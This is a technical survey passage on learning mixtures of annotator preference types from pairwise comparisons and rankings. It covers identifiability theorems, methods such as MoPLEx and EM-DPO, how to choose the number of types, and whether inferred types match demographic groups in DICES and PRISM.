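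People's inconsistency limits the accuracy of any such prediction. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If someone picks their favoured answer with probability $p$ each time, they repeat their choice with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $p=0.8$. Even a perfect model of these people would therefore predict only about 80% of their choices. This estimate is rough because it is based on 75 comparisons.

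*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) provides evidence that standards depend partly on the annotator and partly on the setting. On the Community Alignment dataset, giving each annotator their own weights on subjective features improved predictions. Reddit users tended to favour jokes and informality, while annotators in PRISM and Anthropic's data tended to reject them.

A lasting difference between annotators may still come from how they interpret the criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If each sticks to one meaning, their choices will look like those of three annotator types. Developers might then train separate rewards for people who want the same thing but read the instructions differently, when they should have clarified the instructions. Consistency checks can't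 detect this, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend methods such as interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria.

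## Can hidden types be recovered from comparisons?

Every method that infers types relies on the comparisons containing enough information about the people who made them. A developer has to determine each type's reward function and mixing weight, and separately work out which type a particular annotator belongs to. Recruiting more annotators can help with the first task, but only more choices from the same person can help to identify that person's type.

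A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information about whoever made it, even when the developer knows the components perfectly. In the running example, with 70% type A and 30% type B, identifying someone's type with certainty takes 0.88 bits on average, and one comparison provides 0.41. Having only two outcomes also limits how accurately anyone can sort people, because for a given pair, a sorting rule can assign people to at most two types, one for each outcome. With $K$ equally common types and one comparison per person, the rule is right at most $2/K$ of the time, or 17% with 12 types.

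### Two populations with the same data

Even the components can be impossible to determine. Imagine a population in which 40% of people are type A, who pick the detailed answer 88.1% of the time, and the other 60% choose at random. The detailed answer wins as often as in the running example:

$$0.7 \times 0.881 + 0.3 \times 0.119 \;=\; 0.4\times 0.881 + 0.6 \times 0.5 \;\approx\; 0.652.$$

The two rates are exactly equal because equal numbers of type A and type B annotators produce an even split, just as random choosers do. If each person makes only one comparison, we cannot tell whether 30% of people want short answers or nobody does, however much data we collect.

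The table shows two ways to tell the populations apart. In the last row, people choose among a detailed, a medium and a short answer, and each person's reward for the medium answer is halfway between their rewards for the other two.

| Data from each person | Outcome | 70% type A, 30% type B | 40% type A, 60% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | Picks the detailed answer | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Two pairs | Picks the detailed answer twice | 54.7% | 46.0% |
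| One choice of three | Picks the medium answer | 24.5% | 29.8% |

Two comparisons per person still don't fully determine a mixture of two types. If every pair has the same gap for a given type, as in this example, the mixture has three unknowns: two gaps and one mixing weight. Two comparisons per person supply only two independent numbers, such as the overall win rate and the rate of picking the detailed answer twice. A population in which 60% of people pick the detailed answer 94% of the time and 40% pick it 22% of the time would match the true population on both. A third comparison separates the two populations, but only slightly. The chance of picking the detailed answer all three times is 47.9% in the true population and 49.9% in the other.

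### Opposed tastes

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that binary choices can hide a distribution of tastes by taking the cancellation to its limit. Their rewards are linear, as in the analysis of pooled fitting, so a person with taste vector $w$ picks the first answer with probability $\sigma(X^\top w)$, where $X$ is the feature difference. Half of the population has taste $w$ and the other half $-w$. Since $\sigma(t)+\sigma(-t)=1$, the first answer's win rate is

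$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(X^\top w) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-X^\top w) = \tfrac12$$

for every pair. The result doesn't depend on $w$, so a population split between fierce opponents produces the same data as one with mild disagreements or one that doesn't care at all.

They conclude that binary comparisons are fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse preferences, regardless of the size of the dataset. But a counterexample shows only that some populations are hidden. Li, Zhang and Bing (2026), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, work out exactly which ones. The logistic function minus one half is odd, meaning that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. The population's win rate is therefore

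$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[\sigma(X^\top w)\big] = \frac12 + \frac12\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[\tanh(X^\top w/2)\big],$$

and the power series of $\tanh$ contains only odd powers. Win rates over many different $X$ reveal the averages of $X^\top w$, $(X^\top w)^3$ and so on, but not the averages of the even powers, which include the square and so the spread of tastes. Two populations produce the same data if, for every taste $w$, the share of people with $w$ minus the share with $-w$ is the same in both. In the running example this excess is 40 percentage points, and the share of type B could be anything from 0% to 30%.

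If no type has an opposite, nothing cancels. Li, Zhang and Bing prove that one anonymous comparison per person then identifies a mixture of finitely many types, under these conditions:

- No type chooses at random, and no two types have exactly opposite taste vectors.
- The feature differences vary continuously in every direction around zero.
- All taste vectors lie within some finite distance of zero.

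The theorem allows more types than features, unlike an earlier theorem for logistic mixtures. It also rules out every competing distribution within the same distance, including continuous ones. The running example is unusually hard because both of its populations violate the first condition, one with opposed types and the other with random choosers.

Real annotators are unlikely to be exact opposites, because they usually share some preferences. Suppose the detailed answer in a pair is also more accurate, which adds 1 to its reward for everyone. In the population with 30% type B, the detailed answer now wins 75% of the time. In the population where 60% of people care only about accuracy, it wins 82% of the time. A few hundred such comparisons would distinguish the two populations.

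This is still a fragile way to find types. With one comparison per person, types show up only in how win rates change as the difference between answers grows. Suppose 70% of people gain 2 units of reward for each unit of added detail and 30% lose 1. Their combined win rates are almost the same as those of a population in which 42.5% of people gain 3.3 units and the rest choose at random. The rates match closely when the answers differ by 1 or 3 units of detail, but at 0.3 units they are 58.0% and 59.7%. Telling the two populations apart with reasonable confidence would take about 3,000 comparisons at that 0.3-unit difference. The inference also depends on the randomness in people's choices following the logistic formula exactly. If it doesn't, a mixture model may account for the mismatch by adding types that don't exist.

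### A third option

A choice among three answers breaks the symmetry. When half of the people strongly prefer detailed answers and half strongly prefer short ones, few of them pick the medium answer, whereas people who don't care pick it a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues build on this with a theorem that Fox and co-authors published in 2012. It states that one choice per person identifies the whole distribution of taste vectors, with no assumption about its shape, if four conditions hold:

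- People choose among at least three options.
- The features of each option can take any value in some region around zero.
- Tastes are independent of the features of the options that people see.
- The distribution of tastes does not have very heavy tails. With $m_l = \mathbb{E}\|w\|^l$, all these moments must be finite and $\sum_l m_l^{-1/l}$ must be infinite.

Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy the condition on tails. The independence condition is plausible when developers assign prompts at random, but it fails if users write their own prompts and users with different tastes ask about different things.

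The region around zero is harder to cover with language models, because features such as detail and accuracy tend to vary together. The theorem also assumes that the features are known and the rewards are linear. In the table above, for example, people pick the medium answer 24.5% of the time if its reward is halfway between the other two. If that reward could take any value, a developer could explain a different rate by changing it instead of the mix of types.

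### Recovering one person at a time

With enough comparisons from one person, a developer doesn't need a mixture to learn that person's taste. The Bradley-Terry model gives a linear equation for each pair:

$$X_j^\top w = \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j},$$

where $p_j$ is the person's probability of picking the first answer in pair $j$. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that these equations have a unique solution if the feature differences $X_1,\dots,X_m$ span all $d$ dimensions of the feature space. This works even for people with opposed tastes, because nobody else's choices enter the equations.

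Learning each person's preferences separately takes at least $d$ comparisons per person, which could be thousands with a language model's features. Even that number assumes the developer knows each probability $p_j$, whereas one judgment of a pair shows only whether the person picked the first answer. In practice, the developer needs either a strong prior or many more comparisons than features. Grouping people into types reduces the number of comparisons needed from each person. In the running example, three per person are enough to determine the components, although the types of some individuals would remain uncertain.

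### Rankings of a fixed list

Rankings contain more information than single choices. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If $r(y)$ is the reward of answer $y$, the probability of the ranking $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_m$ is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{m-1} \frac{e^{r(y_t)}}{\sum_{l=t}^{m} e^{r(y_l)}}.$$

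A Plackett-Luce mixture has $k$ types with different rewards, and each person's complete ranking comes from one type. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) prove in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that $k$ types are not identifiable from complete rankings of $m$ alternatives when $m \le 2k-1$. Two types therefore need at least four alternatives, and three types need at least six.

Their proof shows how to construct counterexamples. Suppose people rank answers X, Y and Z, and everyone likes Y and Z equally. A type is then described by how often its members rank X first. Each ranking is equally common in both populations in the table below.

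| Population | X ranked first | X ranked second | X ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% rank X first 40% of the time, 30% rank it first 80% of the time | 52.0% | 29.3% | 18.7% |
| 20% rank X first 20% of the time, 80% rank it first 60% of the time | 52.0% | 29.3% | 18.7% |

Someone with no preference among the three answers would rank X first a third of the time. In the population on the first line, both types prefer X to the alternatives, while in the population on the second line, a fifth of people like X less than the alternatives. Even with unlimited rankings of these three answers, a developer could not determine whether that minority exists.

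The recipe works because, when Y and Z are equally good, we learn only X's position from a ranking, and there are just $m$ positions. Two mixtures of $k$ types involve $2k$ different distributions over these positions. When $m$ is smaller than $2k$, some weighted combination of the distributions must equal zero. Zhao and colleagues show how to choose the weights so that half are positive and half are negative. Moving the negative half to the other side of the equation gives two different mixtures that predict the same rankings.

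They also prove two positive results. Two types are always identifiable from complete rankings of four or more alternatives. For larger mixtures, they prove generic identifiability, which means that the exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of all possible parameter settings. It holds when there are at least six alternatives and

$$k \le \left\lfloor \frac{m-2}{2}\right\rfloor !$$

This allows two types with six alternatives, six types with eight, and 24 types with ten. The counterexample with X, Y and Z requires Y and Z to be exactly equal for everyone, which would rarely happen with real rewards.

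The results cast doubt on at least one published analysis. Gormley and Murphy used rankings of five candidates to describe four voting blocs in an Irish election. The negative theorem covers the case of four types and five alternatives, and the generic theorem requires more alternatives for that many types. Zhao and colleagues warn that a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

The question was open for anonymous pairs until Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that two Bradley-Terry types are generically identifiable when people compare at least five items. Four items are too few because they leave more unknowns than equations. With $n$ items, each type has $n-1$ free scores, and the mixing weight brings the total to $2n-1$ unknowns. Each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs has one win rate, which gives one equation. Four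 items therefore give six equations for seven unknowns, and five items give ten equations for nine. Enough equations don't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry to show that almost all cases have as many solutions as one well-chosen case, which they checked by computer.

### Rewards shared across prompts

These theorems allow every item to have its own score, but they assume that many people judge the same few items, which rarely happens in preference datasets. If each prompt has only one pair of answers and the rewards can take any value, two types give each prompt two unknowns, the reward gap between the answers for each type, and at most one win rate to determine them. A developer can find types only by assuming that each type has one reward function that applies to all prompts.

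The shared function also has to match types correctly across prompts. Suppose that half of all people always prefer detail and half always prefer brevity, and that the data are anonymous. A model would predict the same win rates on every prompt if it instead had one half prefer detail about medicine and brevity about the weather, and the other half prefer the reverse. Longer rankings would not help, because each ranking concerns only one prompt. If the types made up different shares of the population, a developer could use those shares to match them across prompts. With equal shares, the developer can rule out the second model only if the reward function can't represent its preferences. A linear reward for length can't favor detail about medicine and brevity about the weather, but a neural network that takes the prompt as input can.

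Sharing therefore makes identification easier when the reward function is simple, as Li, Zhang and Bing prove for linear rewards. A flexible reward function weakens this guarantee. Knowing which annotator made each comparison would solve the problem directly, since the same person's choices on a medical prompt and a weather prompt would show which preferences go together.

### A test with pairs and triples

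Chidambaram and colleagues tested their theory on 990 phrases that describe personality, such as "act wild and crazy". Each phrase has a score of −1, 0 or 1 on one of five traits. They simulated users who each had one of three personalities, represented as a list of weights on the traits. The first two were opposites, $(3, 0, 2, 0, -2.5)$ and $(-3, 0, -2, 0, 2.5)$, and each made up 30% of users. The third was $(0, 2, 0, 2, 0)$. Each user made one choice, from either two or three phrases.

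The table shows how often the resulting policies ranked a new pair correctly. For methods with several policies, each personality's score comes from the policy that gave that personality's preferred phrases the largest average advantage. Cluster DPO is the baseline that groups users by the content of what they chose.

| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
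| Trained on true types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, triples | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Cluster DPO, triples | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| Cluster DPO, pairs | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| Single policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

With pairwise comparisons, the choices of the two opposed personalities cancel exactly, and EM-DPO did hardly better for them than a single policy. Three-way comparisons raised its accuracy by 7 points for one personality and 3 for the other, but policies trained on the true types scored about 18 points higher still. Even when types are identifiable in theory, EM may not find them from one choice per person.

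The gains are also small enough to treat with caution. A single policy that agrees with one personality must disagree with its opposite, so its two accuracies should add up to about 100%. They add up to 104.4%, which suggests errors of a couple of points. A choice among three phrases also contains more information than a choice between two, whether or not the types are opposed. Cluster DPO, which does not use the mixture likelihood, also gained 1 or 2 points from triples. Picking the best policy for each personality also favours any method whose policies lean in different directions.

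### MoPLEx

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits Plackett-Luce mixtures to a language model's answers. It illustrates the value of longer rankings with two equally common types, one that ranks four answers A, B, C, D and another that ranks them B, A, D, C. If people rank only three of the answers at a time, the data look the same as if the types ranked them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. The types disagree about A and B and about C and D, but no ranking of three answers includes both pairs. A person who compared A with B and then C with D would show which preferences go together without ranking all four.

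MoPLEx assigns a type to each ranking instead of each person. It starts with the annotators' ranking of $m$ answers, generates more answers with the base model until there are $m'$, and places all the new ones at the bottom in no particular order. It then fits the mixture by EM, with a separate small adapter for each type. Scoring every answer under every type would be expensive, so MoPLEx scores only a few "anchor" answers exactly. For an answer $y$ and an anchor $y_0$, it uses the approximation

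$$r(x,y) \approx r(x,y_0) + \nabla_h r(x,y_0)\cdot\big(h(x,y)-h(x,y_0)\big),$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the text at the model's input, and averages the results over all anchors. This cut memory use and running time by up to a factor of three.

In one test, Li and colleagues represented each answer as a list of $k$ integers, and type $c$ ranked answers by the $c$-th integer. With three or four types, a mixture fitted to 100,000 pairs still assigned them to types hardly better than chance. Longer rankings raised its accuracy. The researchers attribute the failure to non-identifiability, but the one-bit limit accounts for part of it. If the integers are independent and never tie, a developer who knew the types exactly could assign only 58% of pairs to the right type with three types and 47% with four. The mixture scored about 33% and 25%, so it had also failed to learn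 the types. These types aren't opposites, and a model restricted to linear rewards might have found them.

The main tests used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and two datasets. UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, ranked separately by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, and the task was to tell which criterion produced each ranking. PERSONA has pairs judged from the perspective of 12 demographic profiles.

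| Method | UltraFeedback, 4 criteria | PERSONA, 12 profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 8% |
| MiCRo | 26.6% | 19.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2% | 18.4% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |

The earlier mixture models did poorly on UltraFeedback, where every method had to infer the criterion from a single ranking. MaxMin-RLHF sorted all 60 simulated users correctly in its own test, but there it could combine many choices from each user. A single ranking should be enough, since four answers have 24 possible orders and there are only four criteria, and MoPLEx inferred the criterion correctly for most rankings.

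### Ranking the generated answers last

MoPLEx's extra answers are meant to make the types identifiable, but no annotator has judged them. The base model generates them without any information about who ranked the originals, and MoPLEx ranks them last by assumption, whatever that person prefers. They therefore can't contain any new information about the annotator.

The assumption is partly true. When Li and colleagues scored the generated answers with reward models trained on each UltraFeedback criterion, over 81% ranked below the original answers and none reached the top two positions. The generated answers may still help training by teaching every type to avoid weak answers. In an ablation on UltraFeedback, removing them lowered ranking accuracy by about 4 points, but the researchers did not report the effect on clustering.

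The assumption also changes the responsibilities. In the running example, picking the detailed answer multiplies the odds of type A over type B by 7.4. If a generated answer is added that each type likes as much as its less favoured original, type A members would rank the short answer above the generated one half of the time, while type B members would do so 88% of the time. Placing the generated answer last therefore counts as evidence for type B, and the factor falls from 7.4 to 4.2, although the annotator has made no new judgment.

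Li and colleagues argue that the method makes $k$ types identifiable if it adds at least $k$ answers with distinct scores, but their proof has a gap. It requires a matrix to have rank $2k$, but in one of the cases it considers, the rank is at most $k+1$. It also uses the rates at which people rank generated answers first, which the method never observes. An earlier theorem is evidence against the claim. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, Zhao and Xia (2019) prove that if people rank only their top $l$ alternatives, the rankings don't identify $k$ types when $l \le 2k-2$. For example, ranking the top four answers is not enough to identify four types, however many other answers are left unranked.

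The PERSONA result is the hardest to explain. Each ranking began as one choice between two answers, so by the one-bit limit no method could identify more than about 17% of the profiles from the choice alone. The earlier mixtures scored 18% to 20%, about as high as possible given that the groups differed somewhat in size. MoPLEx scored 57%, so it must have used something besides the choice. The prompts or original answers may have differed between profiles. Because the rankings place generated answers below the original two, a type's likelihood depends on how much higher its reward scores the original answers than generic text. MoPLEx could therefore group comparisons by what the answers say as well as by which one was chosen.

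Developers could get real information from the extra answers by having annotators rank them too, and the rankings may not need to be long. Zhao and Xia prove that two types are identifiable if some people rank their top two alternatives and others compare pairs, or if people pick a single favourite from sets of two, three and four alternatives. Like the other ranking theorems, these results require many people to judge the same alternatives.

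## How many types, and whether small groups survive

A developer has to decide how many types to fit, even when the comparisons contain enough information to recover them. A model with too few types assigns a small group the reward of a larger one, and a model with too many includes some types that describe only chance patterns in the data.

The training data can't determine the number of types, because a mixture with $K+1$ types can copy any mixture with $K$ types by giving the extra one zero weight. The best achievable likelihood therefore never falls as $K$ grows, and it usually rises because another reward can fit a few more chance patterns in the data. For anonymous data, Li, Zhang and Bing use a classical argument to show that some mixture with at most one more type than there are comparisons reaches the highest likelihood of any distribution of tastes within a fixed range, but this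 bound is too high to help choose $K$.

### Three ways to choose K

Developers can compare mixtures by their likelihood on held-out data, which doesn't reward fitting noise in the training data. But the number of types that predicts best may not be the number in the population. Li, Zhang and Bing found that in simulations with eight true types, cross-validation chose more than eight components in 47 of 50 runs with three features and in 46 of 50 with fifty features. Held-out likelihood can also miss a small group, since a large improvement for 5% of people barely changes the average.

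The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) uses all the data for fitting and charges for each parameter. With $N$ annotators, an extra type with $p$ parameters must raise the log-likelihood by more than

$$\frac{p}{2}\log N.$$

The derivation of this penalty assumes that the data determine every parameter. That assumption fails when the model includes an unneeded type, because a type with zero weight can have any reward. BIC also counts every weight in a neural network as a full parameter, which favours too few types. If the choice formula is wrong, BIC instead selects extra types as the data grow, because they compensate for the mismatch.

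A third approach is to fit each $K$ from several random starts and trust a grouping that keeps reappearing. This may miss a real group of 5% of annotators if only some starts find it. It may also accept a false grouping, because a smooth spread of tastes along one main direction tends to split in the same place every time.

### The price of a 5% group

Suppose that 1,000 annotators make ten comparisons each. In every pair, 950 of them have a reward gap of 2 in favour of one answer, and 50 dissenters have a gap of 2 in favour of the other. The majority's answer wins 84.3% of the comparisons, so the log-likelihood of a single reward is about

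$$10{,}000\,(0.843\log 0.843 + 0.157\log 0.157) \approx -4{,}351.$$

If the types were known, the log-likelihood would be $-3{,}653$. The mixture has to infer them, which lowers the log-likelihood by about 197, to $-3{,}850$. The gain from the separate component is therefore about 501.

The table compares such gains with the BIC penalty. The extra type adds one parameter for each feature of its reward and one for its mixing weight.

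| Features in the reward | BIC penalty | Smallest group that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 person |
| 10 | 38 | 5 people |
| 100 | 349 | 35 people |
| 3,000 | 10,365 | None |

The 5% group survives until the reward has about 140 features. With one feature, a single contrarian can get a separate type, although that person may have misread the instructions. With 3,000 features, a typical size for a linear layer on top of a language model, no group survives, whatever its size. Flipping a coin for all 10,000 choices has a log-likelihood of $-6{,}931$, so even a perfect mixture could improve on it by at most 6,931, which is too little to offset BIC's penalty for adding a type. BIC is therefore of little use for choosing how many types to fit when the reward models are large.

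These figures are for dissenters who disagree with the majority on every comparison. If they disagree on only two of their ten comparisons, the gain falls from 501 to 18, which is enough to justify a reward with about four features.

### Fitting the whole distribution of tastes

Li, Zhang and Bing's method avoids choosing $K$. It uses the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimator, which finds the distribution of taste vectors that makes the observed choices most probable, without assuming the distribution's shape or the number of types. The only restriction is a maximum length for the taste vectors, because without one the best fit might require infinitely strong preferences.

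The problem is easier than it sounds because the log-likelihood is concave in the distribution, so it has no inferior peaks. A computer still has to represent the distribution somehow, and Li, Zhang and Bing use $M$ particles, each with a taste vector $w_m$ and a weight $\eta_m$. The predicted probability of choosing the first answer in comparison $j$ is

$$p_j = \sum_{m=1}^M \eta_m\,\sigma(X_j^\top w_m),$$

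where $X_j$ is the feature difference. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Scatter the particles at random over the allowed region and find the best weights for them.
2. Hold the weights fixed and move each particle many times by
$$w_m \leftarrow w_m + \frac{a}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \rho_j\,\sigma'(X_j^\top w_m)\,X_j,$$
where $a$ is the step size and $\rho_j$ is $1/p_j$ if the annotator chose the first answer and $-1/(1-p_j)$ otherwise. Bring back any particle that leaves the region.
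3. Hold the particles fixed, find the best weights again, and return to step 2.

Because $\rho_j$ is largest for choices to which the mixture gave low probability, particles move toward tastes that would explain those choices. Ordinary gradient ascent would multiply each step by $\eta_m$, so a particle with 5% of the weight would move at a twentieth of the speed. The algorithm omits this factor, so even a particle with zero weight can move somewhere useful and then gain weight.

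With enough particles, the likelihood converges to the best possible value for any dataset, with high probability over the random start, and the shortfall after $t$ rounds is at most proportional to $1/t$. The theorem gives no usable estimate of how many particles are needed. A second theorem covers populations with finitely many types, whose shares must all exceed some minimum and whose tastes must be neither too similar nor nearly opposite. The mean squared error in predicted choice rates then falls to about $(\log n)^{d+1}/n$ for $n$ comparisons and $d$ features, ignoring constants. With 50 features and 20,000 comparisons, this expression is far greater than 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a dataset of that size.

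The experiments were all simulations, most with 18,000 training comparisons and 64 particles. Li, Zhang and Bing varied the true number of types from 2 to 20. The method predicted about as well as EM given the true number, with EM slightly ahead when there were few types and slightly behind when there were many. EM with six types did well when there were six or fewer true types, but got worse as the number rose above six.

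The method treats every comparison as if it came from a different person. In principle, it could instead use the joint probability of all the choices one annotator made. The log-likelihood would still be concave in the distribution, but the convergence theorems don't cover that case.

Dirichlet-process priors are the Bayesian alternative, allowing unlimited types but favouring a few large ones. Under the prior, the next annotator joins each existing type with probability proportional to its size, or starts a new one with a small probability set by a concentration parameter $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$ and 1,000 annotators, the expected number of types is about 7.5. Updating the prior on the annotators' choices gives a distribution over $K$ instead of a single value. However, these models tend to add tiny clusters that don't correspond to real groups, so their count of types should also be interpreted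 with care.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a simpler method, fitting a mixture to choices made by language models and setting only a maximum number of components. Each component has a "luck" parameter, the probability that a choice is a coin flip, so the mixture can account for random choices without an extra ranking.

### How training loses small groups

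A group large enough to detect can still disappear during training. One cause is starting the groups with nearly equal rewards. Starting with equal mixing weights, as MoPLEx and EM-DPO do, is less harmful because EM can correct them quickly. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) describes an option that assigns people to the initial groups at random. In the example above, this would put about 25 dissenters in each half, so both rewards would start close to the pooled one.

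By a rough calculation, the difference between the two rewards then nearly triples in each early round of EM if the dissenters disagree on all ten comparisons, but grows by about a fifth if they disagree on only two. In the second case, the two gaps would typically start 0.13 apart by chance and be about 0.35 apart after five rounds, when the true difference is 4. Clustering people by sensitive attributes, the other option in the same paper, helps only if the dissent follows those attributes. Scattering many particles doesn't depend on that, and in Li, Zhang and Bing's simulations it did about as well as EM with the right $K$ and five random starts.

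Hard assignment has a different problem: a reward trained on very few people may memorise their choices and then lose those people to another type. Hard assignment also needs the types to differ at the start. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides users into a majority and a minority according to which of two language models assigns their dialogues a higher probability. Both models start as copies of the same one, so every user is tied in the first round unless something else breaks the tie.

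PREC's leaky updates let every user count a little toward every type. With a pretrained network, these updates raised the average satisfaction of the worst-off 30% of simulated users by 2% to 32% across all four of Kim and colleagues' robot tasks. Those users may not have belonged to small types, so this is only indirect evidence that leaky updates protect small groups.

Penalties that favour equal weights, such as MiCRo's, can remove a minority altogether. Suppose MiCRo fits two heads to anonymous data from the 5% example. With equal weights, the heads' predicted win rates for the majority's answer must average 84.3%. Since neither rate can exceed 100%, both must be at least 68.6%, so both heads score the majority's answer higher. This solution fits the anonymous data perfectly and has the lowest possible penalty.

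The remedy is to learn the weights from the data. Li, Zhang and Bing compared their algorithm with a version that kept all 64 weights equal. Learning the weights gave more accurate predictions when there were many features, and the advantage increased as the feature differences grew.

Random splits of the data can also hide a small group. If a developer sets aside 100 of the 1,000 annotators for testing, there is about an 11% chance that at most two of the 50 dissenters are among them. The developer can't balance the split by type because the types are hidden. Five-fold cross-validation reduces the problem by holding out each fifth of the data in turn. In Li, Zhang and Bing's simulations, it mostly chose settings with low test error. With their random type shares, the smallest of eight types would have averaged about 1.6% of the population, but they report only the overall error, which is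 little evidence of whether such types survived.

### What happened when researchers varied K

The clearest plateau comes from MoPLEx. On PERSONA data built from twelve demographic profiles, Li and colleagues report these ranking accuracies:

| Number of components | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 65.2% | 69.6% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

The plateau is consistent with twelve types, but it could have begun anywhere between nine and twelve. Accuracy also depended heavily on the generated answers. With twelve components, lengthening the rankings from 20 answers to 26 raised accuracy from 65.1% to 76.4%, more than increasing the number of components from eight to twelve did. As with MoPLEx's clustering result on the same data, the components may partly reflect the content of the texts instead of the profiles.

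Shen and colleagues found that MiCRo did worse with too few heads, but its performance levelled off once it had enough. Their test favours large mixtures because it scores each attribute by whichever head predicts it best, and a larger mixture has more heads to choose from. With extra heads, the router later needed more labelled examples to learn which head to use. Shen and colleagues suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated, which they say makes the model smaller without reducing its accuracy.

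More types can also make results worse, as in the digital-twin tests in *The Sign Estimator*, where each user made only five comparisons. In PREC, three or five policies served simulated users better than one shared policy or a separate policy for each user. Kim and colleagues let the company deploying the robots choose $K$.

PAL, the method of Chen and colleagues, represents each person's tastes as a weighted average of prototypes, so two prototypes can represent a whole line of tastes, and three a triangle. A third prototype on the line between the first two adds no new tastes. The choice of $K$, the number of prototypes, therefore depends on how many independent ways people differ, and a small group needs a new prototype only if its tastes lie outside the region that the others span.

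### When tastes are continuous

If tastes vary smoothly, there is no true number of types. Suppose people's reward gaps are spread evenly between −2 and 2. With two types, each covering half of the range, the typical error in a person's gap is 0.58. Four types reduce this to 0.29 and eight to 0.14, but each type is then estimated from fewer people. The best $K$ therefore rises with the amount of data.

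The nonparametric estimator can always take the form of a finite set of points, even when the true distribution is continuous, so finding a small number of types is not evidence that people fall into them. Better evidence would be a distribution with many people near each type and few in between. Detecting this pattern requires enough comparisons per person to place individuals accurately. Ten choices are enough to separate people with gaps of 2 and −2, but not to show whether someone's gap is 1 or 2.

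Even if annotators' preferences vary continuously, a developer may want to group them into types to serve them with a few policies. In that case, a redundant type does little harm to predictions, but it could do real harm if the developer trains one policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off type.

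## Whether inferred types match demographic or value groups

Types inferred from choices alone may match familiar groups, such as nations, generations or political camps, because these groups often differ in their average opinions. But demographic traits may explain little of how individuals judge text, in which case each type would contain people of every background. A dataset can give some support to both possibilities, because groups can differ on average even when their members vary so widely that the average is a poor guide to individual judgments.

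### Measuring a match

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from DICES, a dataset in which many raters judge whether a chatbot's conversations are safe. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. The table shows how the White and Black raters, all in the United States, judged the conversation.

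| Raters | Unsafe | Safe or unsure | Share answering "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9 | 16 | 36% |
| Black | 16 | 7 | 70% |

The gap between the groups is 34 percentage points, but race only weakly predicts an individual rater's answer. Guessing each group's majority answer is right for 32 of the 48 raters (67%), while always guessing "unsafe" is right for 52%. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and it is an unusually clear case.

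Suppose a model sorted these raters into two types according to their answers. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well the types match the racial groups by looking at pairs of people. Let $A$ be the number of pairs who share a type, $B$ the number who share a group, and $S$ the number who share both. If $E$ is the value of $S$ expected by chance, which is $AB$ divided by the total number of pairs, then

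$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S-E}{\frac12(A+B)-E}.$$

Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The raters in the table score 0.09.

Mutual information instead measures how much a person's type reveals about their group. If $\eta_k$ is the share of people in type $k$ and $H$ is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, then

$$I = H(\text{group}) - \sum_k \eta_k\, H(\text{group}\mid \text{type } k).$$

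In the example, this quantity is 0.08 bits out of a maximum of 1. *Are you sure?* (2025) uses the same quantity, under the name Jensen-Shannon divergence, to compare the demographic make-up of four clusters of annotators.

Researchers can also measure how much raters' traits explain about their ratings, without inferring types. If traits explain very little, types that capture most of the differences between raters can't closely match demographic groups.

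### How much of raters' differences traits explain

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, studied eight datasets of safety ratings with multilevel models. For rater $i$ and item $j$, the basic form is

$$\text{rating}_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta\cdot \text{traits}_i + u_i + v_j + e_{ij},$$

where $u_i$ is the rater's lasting tendency to give high or low ratings, $v_j$ is the same for the item, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. They fitted the model with and without traits and measured how far the traits reduced the variance of $u_i$.

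In PRISM, one of the datasets, 1,500 participants from 75 countries answered a survey about themselves and then rated chatbots' replies to their own prompts (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Accounting for age, gender and ethnicity reduced the rater variance in PRISM by 2.7%, and accounting for cultural zone, a grouping of countries by shared values and history, reduced it by 1.4%. In DICES the reductions were 7.4% and 7.6%. Across all eight datasets, the reductions averaged about 5% for demographics and about 5% for cultural zones. Most of these effects were statistically significant, so the groups differ on average, but nearly all of the lasting variation was between people with the same recorded traits.

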